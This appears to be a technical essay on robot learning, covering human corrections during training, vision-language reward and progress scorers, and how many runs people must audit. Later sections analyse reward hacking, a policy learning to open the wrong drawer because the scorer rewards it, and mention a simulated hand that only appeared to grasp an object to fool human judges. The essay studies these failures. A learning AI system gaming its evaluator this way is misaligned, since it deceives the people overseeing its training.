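The bell task is also a small example of how a robot can succeed in acceptable or unacceptable ways. A robot that comes in from the side may ring the bell but can also tip it over. The reward for ringing the bell didn't specify the direction of approach, and without the preference term, the policy moved quickly to make contact and often went sideways near the bell. With the term included, the arm came down from above, as the person's corrections had shown.

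### Blame for the stretch before a takeover

When a person rescues the robot from a mistake, the robot can also learn to repeat that mistake. Suppose the table robot nearly knocks over a glass, but the person takes over in time and the run ends well. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the final reward back through all the steps, so it rewards the swing toward the glass even though the run succeeded because the person stepped in.

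*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a method meant to remove this credit. A small network first learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how far the task has progressed, on the assumption that a good demonstration progresses at a steady rate. When a run includes a takeover, PACT looks for an earlier point where the estimated progress falls noticeably within four steps. It marks the part of the run from that point until progress recovers or the person takes over.

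It then checks whether the critic disagrees with the person. At the takeover, the disagreement is

$$A = \max\left(Q(s, a_{\text{robot}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{human}}),\ 0\right).$$

PACT subtracts a share of $A$ from the value the critic is learning for each marked step. If the critic gives the robot's action 0.7 and the person's 0.5, then $A$ is 0.2. PACT subtracts the full 0.2 at the last marked step, about 0.045 at a step halfway through, and 0.01 at the first. It subtracts more from later steps based on a guess that the steps nearest the takeover caused it. A second term moves the policy directly toward the person's action, as in OHP-RL.

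The abstract reports a 24.5% higher average success rate and 1.3 times faster convergence. Both figures compare PACT with a single baseline, HIL-SERL, on five tasks with a real arm, and the gain is in percentage points:

| | HIL-SERL | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| Success on the assembly task | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Steps under human control during training | 47.1% | 32.3% |
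| Average training time | 80.7 min | 63.0 min |

The assembly task, in which the robot moves a part from one peg to another, accounts for over 40% of the gain. On the other four tasks, the average rose from 70% to 87.5%. An experiment on one of these four, in which the robot inserts a block into a slot, suggests that correcting the credit helps. After 30 minutes of training, PACT succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 60% without the correction and 80% without the second term.

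It is less clear that the corrected values are accurate. On the marked stretches, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the return that followed by 0.02 to 0.11. PACT's critic underestimated it by 0.04 to 0.15, and its error was larger on four of the five tasks. But the person's intervention contributed to those returns, so they were probably higher than the robot would have earned alone. Some underestimation may therefore be correct.

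Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the progress estimate may fail when a task is repetitive or doesn't advance steadily. Wiping a table has both problems, because the cloth keeps returning to where it was. PACT would probably also miss early causes of failure, such as grasping an object by its wet rim, because they look like normal progress.

### Combining corrections with practice

Physical Intelligence trained its π*0.6 model on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. A person labels each run as a success or failure. The reward is −1 for every step, with a large extra penalty if the run fails. A *value function* learns to predict, from each camera view, the total reward for the rest of the run. In a successful run, this total is minus the number of steps left.

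The method, called RECAP, uses these predictions to judge the robot's own actions. Suppose the table robot appears to have 3,000 steps left and, 50 steps later, has 2,980. It spent 50 steps to get 20 steps closer, so the advantage of what it did is

$$-50 + (-2{,}980) - (-3{,}000) = -30.$$

If it had 2,920 steps left, the advantage would be +30. RECAP compares the advantage with a threshold for the task and assigns a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The policy receives this label as an input during training and learns from both good and bad behaviour. After training, the robot runs with the label set to positive.

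Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Physical Intelligence calls this reasonable if experts always correct well, but says elsewhere in the paper that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which applies RECAP to humanoid robots in shops, labels corrections the same way. The value function evaluates every step the robot takes on its own, so a person's silence doesn't affect the label.

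That leaves a gap in teaching limits. If a person takes control just before the robot carries the casserole over a guest, the detour they steer gets a positive label. The robot's own move toward the guest gets a negative label only if the value function rates it as slow or likely to fail. The value function could rate a quick route over the guest's shoulder as good progress.

Training on the robot's own attempts and on corrections more than doubled its successes per hour at folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved its failures. However, it is hard to say how much the corrections contributed. For box assembly, each of two rounds of training used 600 unaided runs and 360 with corrections. On the T-shirt task, successes per hour rose by 50% without any corrections. In another test without corrections, the robot learned to stop folding shirts with the collar facing down,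 and succeeded 97% of the time.

Physical Intelligence says that a person's corrections fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't have found, but that taking over disrupts the run and doesn't improve subtler qualities such as speed.

In *RL Token*, a later paper from the company, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) refine only the hardest part of a task. They leave the large model unchanged and train a small policy to adjust the action chunks it proposes. The small policy learns from the large model's attempts, its own attempts and human takeovers, while a person labels the end of each run. Success at driving a screw rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot completed the critical parts of the four tasks up to three times faster. On some tasks it became faster than people operating it by remote control, which it couldn't have achieved by copying their corrections.

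### Speaking and pushing

A person can also correct a robot without taking the controls. π*0.6 generates its next subtask as text, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and its motor commands depend on that text. In a model like this, a spoken "use the clean cloth" could replace the model's chosen subtask. *Teaching Robots to Listen and Think Harder* (Physical Intelligence, February 2025) describes a related method, in which a robot works through a complex task step by step and takes in a person's feedback as it goes. Speech is better suited to correcting a wrong choice of cloth than a wrong grip force, and a two-second sentence spans 100 of the table robot's commands.

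Pushing the arm is more precise, but the person has to stand within its reach. Many people in Ajanović and colleagues' study also kept guiding the arm after they had fixed the mistake. A learner that treated every step of such a correction as better than the robot's own action would infer far too much. It would need a way to tell when the person had stopped correcting the robot and was finishing the task for it.

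### Too late, too rare and too long

Knox and Stone assumed that nobody reacts in less than 0.2 seconds. If the table robot's elbow moves at half a metre a second, it travels 10 centimetres in that time, and 30 centimetres if the person needs 0.6 seconds. A glass that falls from a table 75 centimetres high hits the floor after about 0.4 seconds. The person can prevent these accidents only by anticipating them and acting before they begin. The alternative is to approve each action before the robot performs it, which slows the robot down.

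Watching a hundred four-minute runs takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, less time than comparing clips of them took. But the person has to watch throughout without pausing, even if they rarely act. If only 1% of the runs are unacceptable, they will see an average of one violation in that time, and have a fraction of a second to stop it. Senft and colleagues warn that teachers under too much pressure make mistakes, and their own teacher reported making a few. She could press a button to delete bad examples from the robot's training data, but that couldn't undo what the robot had already done.

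Mo and colleagues report that longer tasks are also harder for the robot to learn, because it has to keep acting correctly through a longer series of uncertain events. It also learns less reliably when success is hard to recognise from the camera images. Their trained robot finished each task in about 2 to 8 seconds on average, so clearing the table would take 30 to 100 times as long. Robots have learned tasks lasting minutes with help from corrections, as with the boxes and espresso, but Physical Intelligence started with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For the boxes it also collected 720 runs with corrections, which would be 120 hours of expert supervision at ten minutes each.

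## Models that watch and score the robot for the person

Live correction takes many hours of a person's time for every task. To save time, developers can have people judge a sample of runs and train a model to judge the rest. They usually start from a *vision-language model*, which takes images or video together with text and produces text. Suppose a person spends 20 hours labeling 300 of the table robot's four-minute runs, and the model then scores 10,000 more. A person would need about 670 hours to watch those.

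Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed this work in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* and found that methods with similar names often solve different problems. Most of the scorers discussed here assess one or more of three things: whether the robot succeeded, how far it has got through the task, or which of two runs was better.

### Success, progress and preference

A *success detector* judges whether the robot has completed the task. In the simplest case, the robot gets a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of the run. The table robot would then get one number for 12,000 steps, which makes credit assignment difficult.

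A *progress reward model* estimates from video how much of the task the robot has completed at each moment. If the estimate at step $t$ is $p_t$, a number between 0 and 1, the designer can reward the change:

$$r_t = p_t - p_{t-1}.$$

A step that moves the task forward then earns a reward immediately. The rewards for a run add up to $p_T - p_0$, so the robot can't earn more by undoing its work and doing it again.

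Turning a model's preferences between runs into scores takes another stage of training, which can use the Bradley–Terry formula, as with human choices between clips. A model can also compare two moments of the same run. The robot might get +1 if the current image looks closer to the goal than an earlier one, and −1 if further away.

Zhang and colleagues explain that progress is harder to estimate than success because it depends on what happened earlier. If an image shows the gripper holding a cup above the tub, the robot could be about to put the cup in or could have just taken it out. Showing the model more of the video helps it tell which is happening, but a model that needs to see the whole run can't give feedback while the robot is still moving.

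### A dropped cup on the progress curve

Like PACT, many progress models learn from demonstrations by assuming steady progress, so the image halfway through gets 0.5. This doesn't work when the robot makes a mistake and recovers. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings labeled with the stages of the task and the frames in which something went wrong. The target progress value rises steadily within a stage. During an error, it falls at the rate it had been rising, unless that would take it below zero. After the error, it rises fast enough to reach the planned value by the end of the stage.

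Suppose the table holds only five objects, each worth 0.2, and the robot spends 20 seconds on the third, a cup. It drops the cup after 8 seconds and has hold of it again after 12. The rule gives this curve:

| Time | What happens | Progress | Reward since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The robot reaches for the cup | 0.40 | – |
| 8 s | The cup slips | 0.48 | +0.08 |
| 12 s | The robot has hold of it again | 0.44 | −0.04 |
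| 16 s | It carries the cup to the tub | 0.52 | +0.08 |
| 20 s | The cup is in the tub | 0.60 | +0.08 |

The rewards add up to 0.20, the same total the robot would have received without dropping the cup. Unless the designer also penalizes time, the drop doesn't lower the total, even if the cup is now chipped. The chip doesn't affect the depth of the dip either, which depends only on how long the error lasted and how fast the robot was advancing before it.

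### Making failures out of successes

A scorer needs to learn from failures as well as successes, but public collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned some of these demonstrations into examples of failure by changing the instruction paired with the video. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut videos short, so that the task was only partly done. They then added real attempts, good and bad, that people had already scored. This gave 45,072 training examples with scores from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

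They then tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 other examples from real robots. A person checked every label, and the researchers discarded any the person didn't confirm, which probably removed some ambiguous runs. RoboReward 8B, the larger of their two models, was off by 0.67 points on average. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69, GPT-5 by 0.81, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, by 0.91. These general models date from 2025, so later ones may do better.

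The errors varied widely between robots and scenes. On recordings from one two-armed robot, RoboReward 8B was off by 1.39 points, more than twice its overall error. Removing the artificial failures raised the smaller model's error from 0.85 to 1.45.

Lee and colleagues also used the scores to train a real arm on two tasks, with 20 test attempts for each result:

| Source of the reward | Toy onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
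|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each training session lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per run, so the person had to judge at least 86 runs per task. RoboReward replaced all of those judgements and still produced most of the improvement. There were only 20 attempts, so RoboReward's shortfall against the person could be due to chance, but its lead over Gemini is clearer. The comparison with the person is slightly uneven because the person only marked success or failure, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5. In earlier simulations, robots learned faster from models trained to give progress scores than from a model trained to judge success.

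### Learning from comparisons of runs

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained one model to give all three verdicts. Their dataset has over a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. The model learns to estimate progress from successful demonstrations, because it is hard to say how much progress a failed attempt made at each moment. It learns from failures through comparisons, since a successful demonstration is easy to identify as better.

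A program produces the comparisons, so people don't have to make new ones. It ranks a demonstration above a failed attempt at the same task, a run that follows the instruction above a run of some other task, and a video played forwards above one that runs partly backwards. Liang and colleagues report that Robometer's scores ranked runs 14% better on average than those of earlier models. In robot learning experiments, success rates with Robometer were 2.4 to 4.5 times as high as with the best alternative for each use.

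"Better" in these comparisons means closer to completing the task, whereas the people in *Freeform Preference Learning* could also say which run was more hygienic. Even if hygiene counted, Robometer would be unlikely to detect the dirty cloth, because it scores a run from eight images, which for the table robot would be about 34 seconds apart. To score each moment, the designer queries the model again as the run continues. Every query includes the first image and the current one, so the model could receive an image of a spill as it happens. But when the cloth reaches the plate, the eight images may not show it touching the floor two minutes earlier.

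### Whether better scores make better robots

In Lee and colleagues' simulations, more accurate scorers produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that this holds generally. Wu, Yuan and colleagues trained three scorers from the same vision-language model, one to judge completion, one to judge progress and one to compare moments, and used each to improve the same policy on simulated tasks.

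| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% |
| Completion | 57.0% |
| Comparison of moments | 56.6% |
| Progress | 58.9% |
| All three added together | 55.3% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

These differences are small, and each figure comes from a single trained policy, so the order could easily change. Adding the three scores didn't help. They aren't on a common scale, so the sum can give most weight to the least useful one.

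Wu and colleagues tested other scorers in the same way. With Robometer, the policy reached 57.4%. With RoboReward 8B, the winner on its own benchmark, it ended at 53.4%, slightly below where it started. But Lee and colleagues built RoboReward to judge a run at its end, and here it scored the robot every ten steps. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that an accurate progress model may be unsuitable for controlling a robot, and that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress accurately.

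A scorer can also select recordings for a robot to copy. For each of four tasks with real arms, Wu and colleagues scored 60 attempts by the starting policy. They used the best attempts several times, cut others off shortly after the point of highest progress, and discarded the rest. Success rose on all four tasks, from 38% to 57% for putting a toy giraffe in a bowl and from 8% to 88% for pulling a tissue out of a box. When the same vision-language model selected attempts without the extra training, success with the tissue was even higher, at 95%, but success at opening a drawer fell from 47% to 18%. The scorer can be slow here because it runs before the robot is trained. Delays matter more during live training, where a progress score took about 0.36 seconds, enough time for the table robot to receive 18 commands, and a comparison of two moments took seven seconds.

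### Mistakes, recoveries and the order of steps

Wang and colleagues published their recordings as a benchmark for tracking progress through errors. It has 3,156 runs, totaling about 15.7 hours, of one robot turning parcels over and scanning medicine bottles. A mistake, such as a dropped object, occurs in 263 runs, but every run ends in success.

REMORA estimates the robot's progress from images, using a small memory that it updates with each new one. It gives a probability to each possible value of progress instead of predicting a single value. If an image could belong to an early stage or a late one, the middle of the distribution may match neither, so REMORA picks the likely value closest to its previous estimate.

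REMORA's average error on the bottle task was 3.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0 when the researchers took the median of the distribution instead. SARM, an earlier model trained on the same targets, had an error of 3.5 points and was slightly better at putting moments in the right order. REMORA also had the lower error on parcels, at 1.1 points against 1.8, but only one of the 196 parcel test runs contained a mistake.

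These averages show little about how well the models track the robot's mistakes. In the bottle recordings, frames marked as errors amount to about 3% of those labelled with a stage, so a model could miss most mistakes and still have a low average error. In one example from Wang and colleagues, REMORA followed the drop and recovery more closely than SARM did. The method also needs labelled recordings of each task, and the labels would not teach it to remember that a cloth is dirty.

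An older paper, *ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024), directly tested whether models can follow the order of actions. Models had to match over 4,000 videos, each showing one to eight actions, to descriptions. In the hardest problems, the descriptions contained the same actions in different orders, such as putting a fork in a sink before or after picking it up. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, began to do worse beyond four actions, and its score had fallen by about half at eight. Two smaller models scored barely higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer.

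When the descriptions also differed in their actions and objects, a model could often match them to the images even if it ignored the images' order. A scorer can therefore do well on long tasks by recognising what is in the images, but fail when only the order matters.

There don't seem to be published ViSTa results for 2026 models, so it isn't clear how much of this gap remains. The nearest evidence comes from easier or different tests. Wu and colleagues' comparison model correctly judged the direction of change between two moments about 85% of the time, and REMORA follows the stages of tasks it has trained on. Cui and colleagues' safety test also used image sequences, but a correct answer required choosing a response as well.

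### Completed, but not acceptable

A robot can tear a napkin while folding it as instructed. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) use this example in *Position* to argue that current scorers miss much of what people care about. They tested three scorers on recordings of real robots that people had rated. For each pair of runs that a person had rated differently, they checked whether the scorer gave the higher score to the run the person had rated higher.

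The scorers agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs when the task was to pick up an object and put it somewhere. For tasks with tools, such as wiping a whiteboard, agreement fell to 52–62%, where guessing would give 50%. Tian and colleagues give examples of what the scorers missed. In one, the robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three scorers still gave high scores. In another, a robot spilled some of the nuts it was pouring onto a plate, while two of the scorers kept raising its reward.

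The lid example is more worrying because the instruction had stated the limit. Stating a rule isn't enough to make the scorer detect when the robot breaks it.

Part of the explanation is what developers have these models predict. Lee and colleagues define every score from 1 to 5 by the final state of the scene. If the table robot burned a guest's arm and then finished clearing the table, a scorer that applied this scale perfectly would give it 5. If the robot tore a napkin, the damage would be visible at the end, but the score would depend on whether "fold the napkin" implies keeping it whole. Models trained on the timing of demonstrations have the same problem, because every demonstration ends at full progress, however careless it was.

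Tian and colleagues propose using more recordings of bad behaviour. They tested this on a small scale by adding examples to the instructions for one scorer, which used GPT-5. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores for the bad runs improved it by about 10% even on the hardest tasks. The scorer had generated those scores itself, and the researchers kept the ones that agreed with human preferences.

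One objection is that the scorers lack information rather than examples, since video doesn't show force or temperature. Tian and colleagues reply that people rejected these runs without feeling any forces themselves. That answers the objection well for the lid and the nuts, but not for a gripper that squeezes a wineglass too hard, which people also miss. Another suggestion is to have scorers estimate their uncertainty. Tian and colleagues think this is very hard to get right for a model trained only on good behaviour, because that training doesn't show how often the model would approve bad behaviour.

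None of these examples involves danger to a person. The ASIMOV tests do, but they measure whether a model recognises a hazard, not what a robot would learn from the model's scores. Wybitul and colleagues mention Guan and colleagues' earlier use of video models to look for undesirable behaviour in whole runs. The results were promising but included surprising failures. For now, it seems safest to treat a high score as evidence that the robot finished the task, and to check separately whether it did so acceptably.

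### When the policy learns the scorer's mistakes

A policy can learn to exploit an automatic judge's mistakes, just as the simulated hand exploited human judges' mistakes by only appearing to grasp an object. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured a case in which the robot improved at its task in some respects while getting worse in others.

The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The policy started with 17.2% successes, and in 14.1% of runs it opened the upper drawer further and failed to open the middle one. The researchers then trained it with several rewards, and these are the changes in percentage points:

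| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Judged by success rate alone, training with Robometer appeared to work. The result also held on a real arm, where each policy type made 120 attempts. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% with the completion signal.

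Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy check, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But in most of the failures the robot achieved hardly anything, and such runs are easy to score. Robometer scored a success above a wrong-drawer run only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the rise with a standard result about training that rewards high scores but penalises moving far from the original policy. If $p_0(c)$ is how often an outcome $c$ occurred before training, its frequency afterwards is proportional to

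$$p_0(c) \times \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid c\right],$$

where $r$ is the score of a run and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. When training is gentle, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average for all the runs it could replace. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

On the drawer task, Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer runs and about 0.18 for other failures. If every run got the average score $r$ for its kind, and training multiplied its frequency by $e^{2r}$ (the 2 is only illustrative), successes would rise from 17% to 30% of runs and wrong-drawer runs from 14% to 23%, while other failures would become less common. The measured rates after training were 27% for successes and 25% for wrong-drawer runs.

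The same reasoning applies to limits. If the table robot often fails to finish, a run that burns a guest but clears the table will score above the average. Training will then make such runs more common, although nobody rewarded the burn. This is an extrapolation, because Luo and colleagues tested only failures with the wrong object, but the formula does not depend on the kind of failure.

### Fresh labels, second opinions and repairs

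People can check for this problem before training by labeling a set of runs from the original policy as successes, wrong-object failures or other failures, and comparing the average score of each group. If wrong-object failures score higher than the runs they could replace, the scorer isn't safe to train with. This check was right in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training.

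The check needed 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for a single training session. For the table robot, that would be 8 to 34 hours of watching instead of 336. But somebody has to name the kind of failure in advance, and the original policy has to produce it often enough for the average to be meaningful. Training can also create behaviour that the original policy never showed, so people would need to label new runs as the policy changes, as they did for the reward models of 2017.

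Using several scorers is a weak safeguard if they make the same mistakes. Robometer and RoboReward both rewarded the wrong drawer, so averaging their scores wouldn't have removed the error. Both are built from versions of the same model, Qwen3-VL, which may explain the shared error. A second check is more useful if its evidence comes from a different source, such as a force sensor or a camera on the other side of the table.

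Another natural approach is to send people the runs on which scorers disagree or seem unsure. One way to find these runs is to reword the instruction, since *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that the same run can get contradictory rewards when the instruction is paraphrased. This would catch some scoring mistakes but miss confident ones. RoboReward gave successes and wrong-drawer runs the same average score of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, so neither would have stood out as doubtful.

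Luo and colleagues also fixed the reward in simulation. After each run, a program returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, re-rendered the images, and gave them to Robometer. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward, because the new images showed it where it had started. Success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9.

This repair stops the reward from encouraging the robot to handle the wrong object, but it also hides any damage to that object, which is a serious drawback for teaching acceptable behaviour. If the table robot knocks over a glass while reaching for a plate, the program will stand the glass up again before the scorer gets the images. Luo and colleagues tried a stricter rule that gave no reward whenever another object moved, but it failed on the drawer task because successful runs also nudged the other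 drawers.

### How many runs a person must audit

However good the scorer is, somebody should check a random sample of the runs it passes. Call a run a *missed violation* if the scorer passes it but the person would reject it. If a share $q$ of the passed runs are missed violations, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of $n$ is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

For a 95% chance, the sample must contain at least

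$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

runs. With $q$ = 1%, that is 299.

| Share of missed violations | Runs to watch | Time at four minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 4 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 20 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 200 hours |

If the person watches 299 runs and finds nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the robot breaks a limit at fewer than about 1% of tables, but they can't conclude that it never does.

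The formula holds only if the person recognises every violation. If they notice only half, they need 598 runs, and if the video doesn't show the fault, no number of runs is enough. The formula also requires a large supply of runs. If the robot has practised on only a hundred tables and one run is bad, the person has to watch 95 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, so sampling spares them only five.

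Auditing the runs with the most uncertain scores can reduce the work if the scorer's mistakes are more common among them. Suppose 1% of all runs contain a missed violation, and half of those are among the 10% of runs with the most uncertain scores. The rate in that group is 5%, so checking 59 runs gives a 95% chance of finding one. Among the remaining runs the rate is about 0.56%, and the same chance requires checking 538. An audit of only the uncertain runs would never find the mistakes that the scorer makes with confidence, such as the wrong drawer.

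An audit also applies only to the policy that produced the runs. In the drawer experiment, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 25% of runs, so a sample from the starting policy would have underestimated the later rate. If the table robot's developers repeated the 299-run audit after each of ten rounds of training, the person would spend about 200 hours watching.
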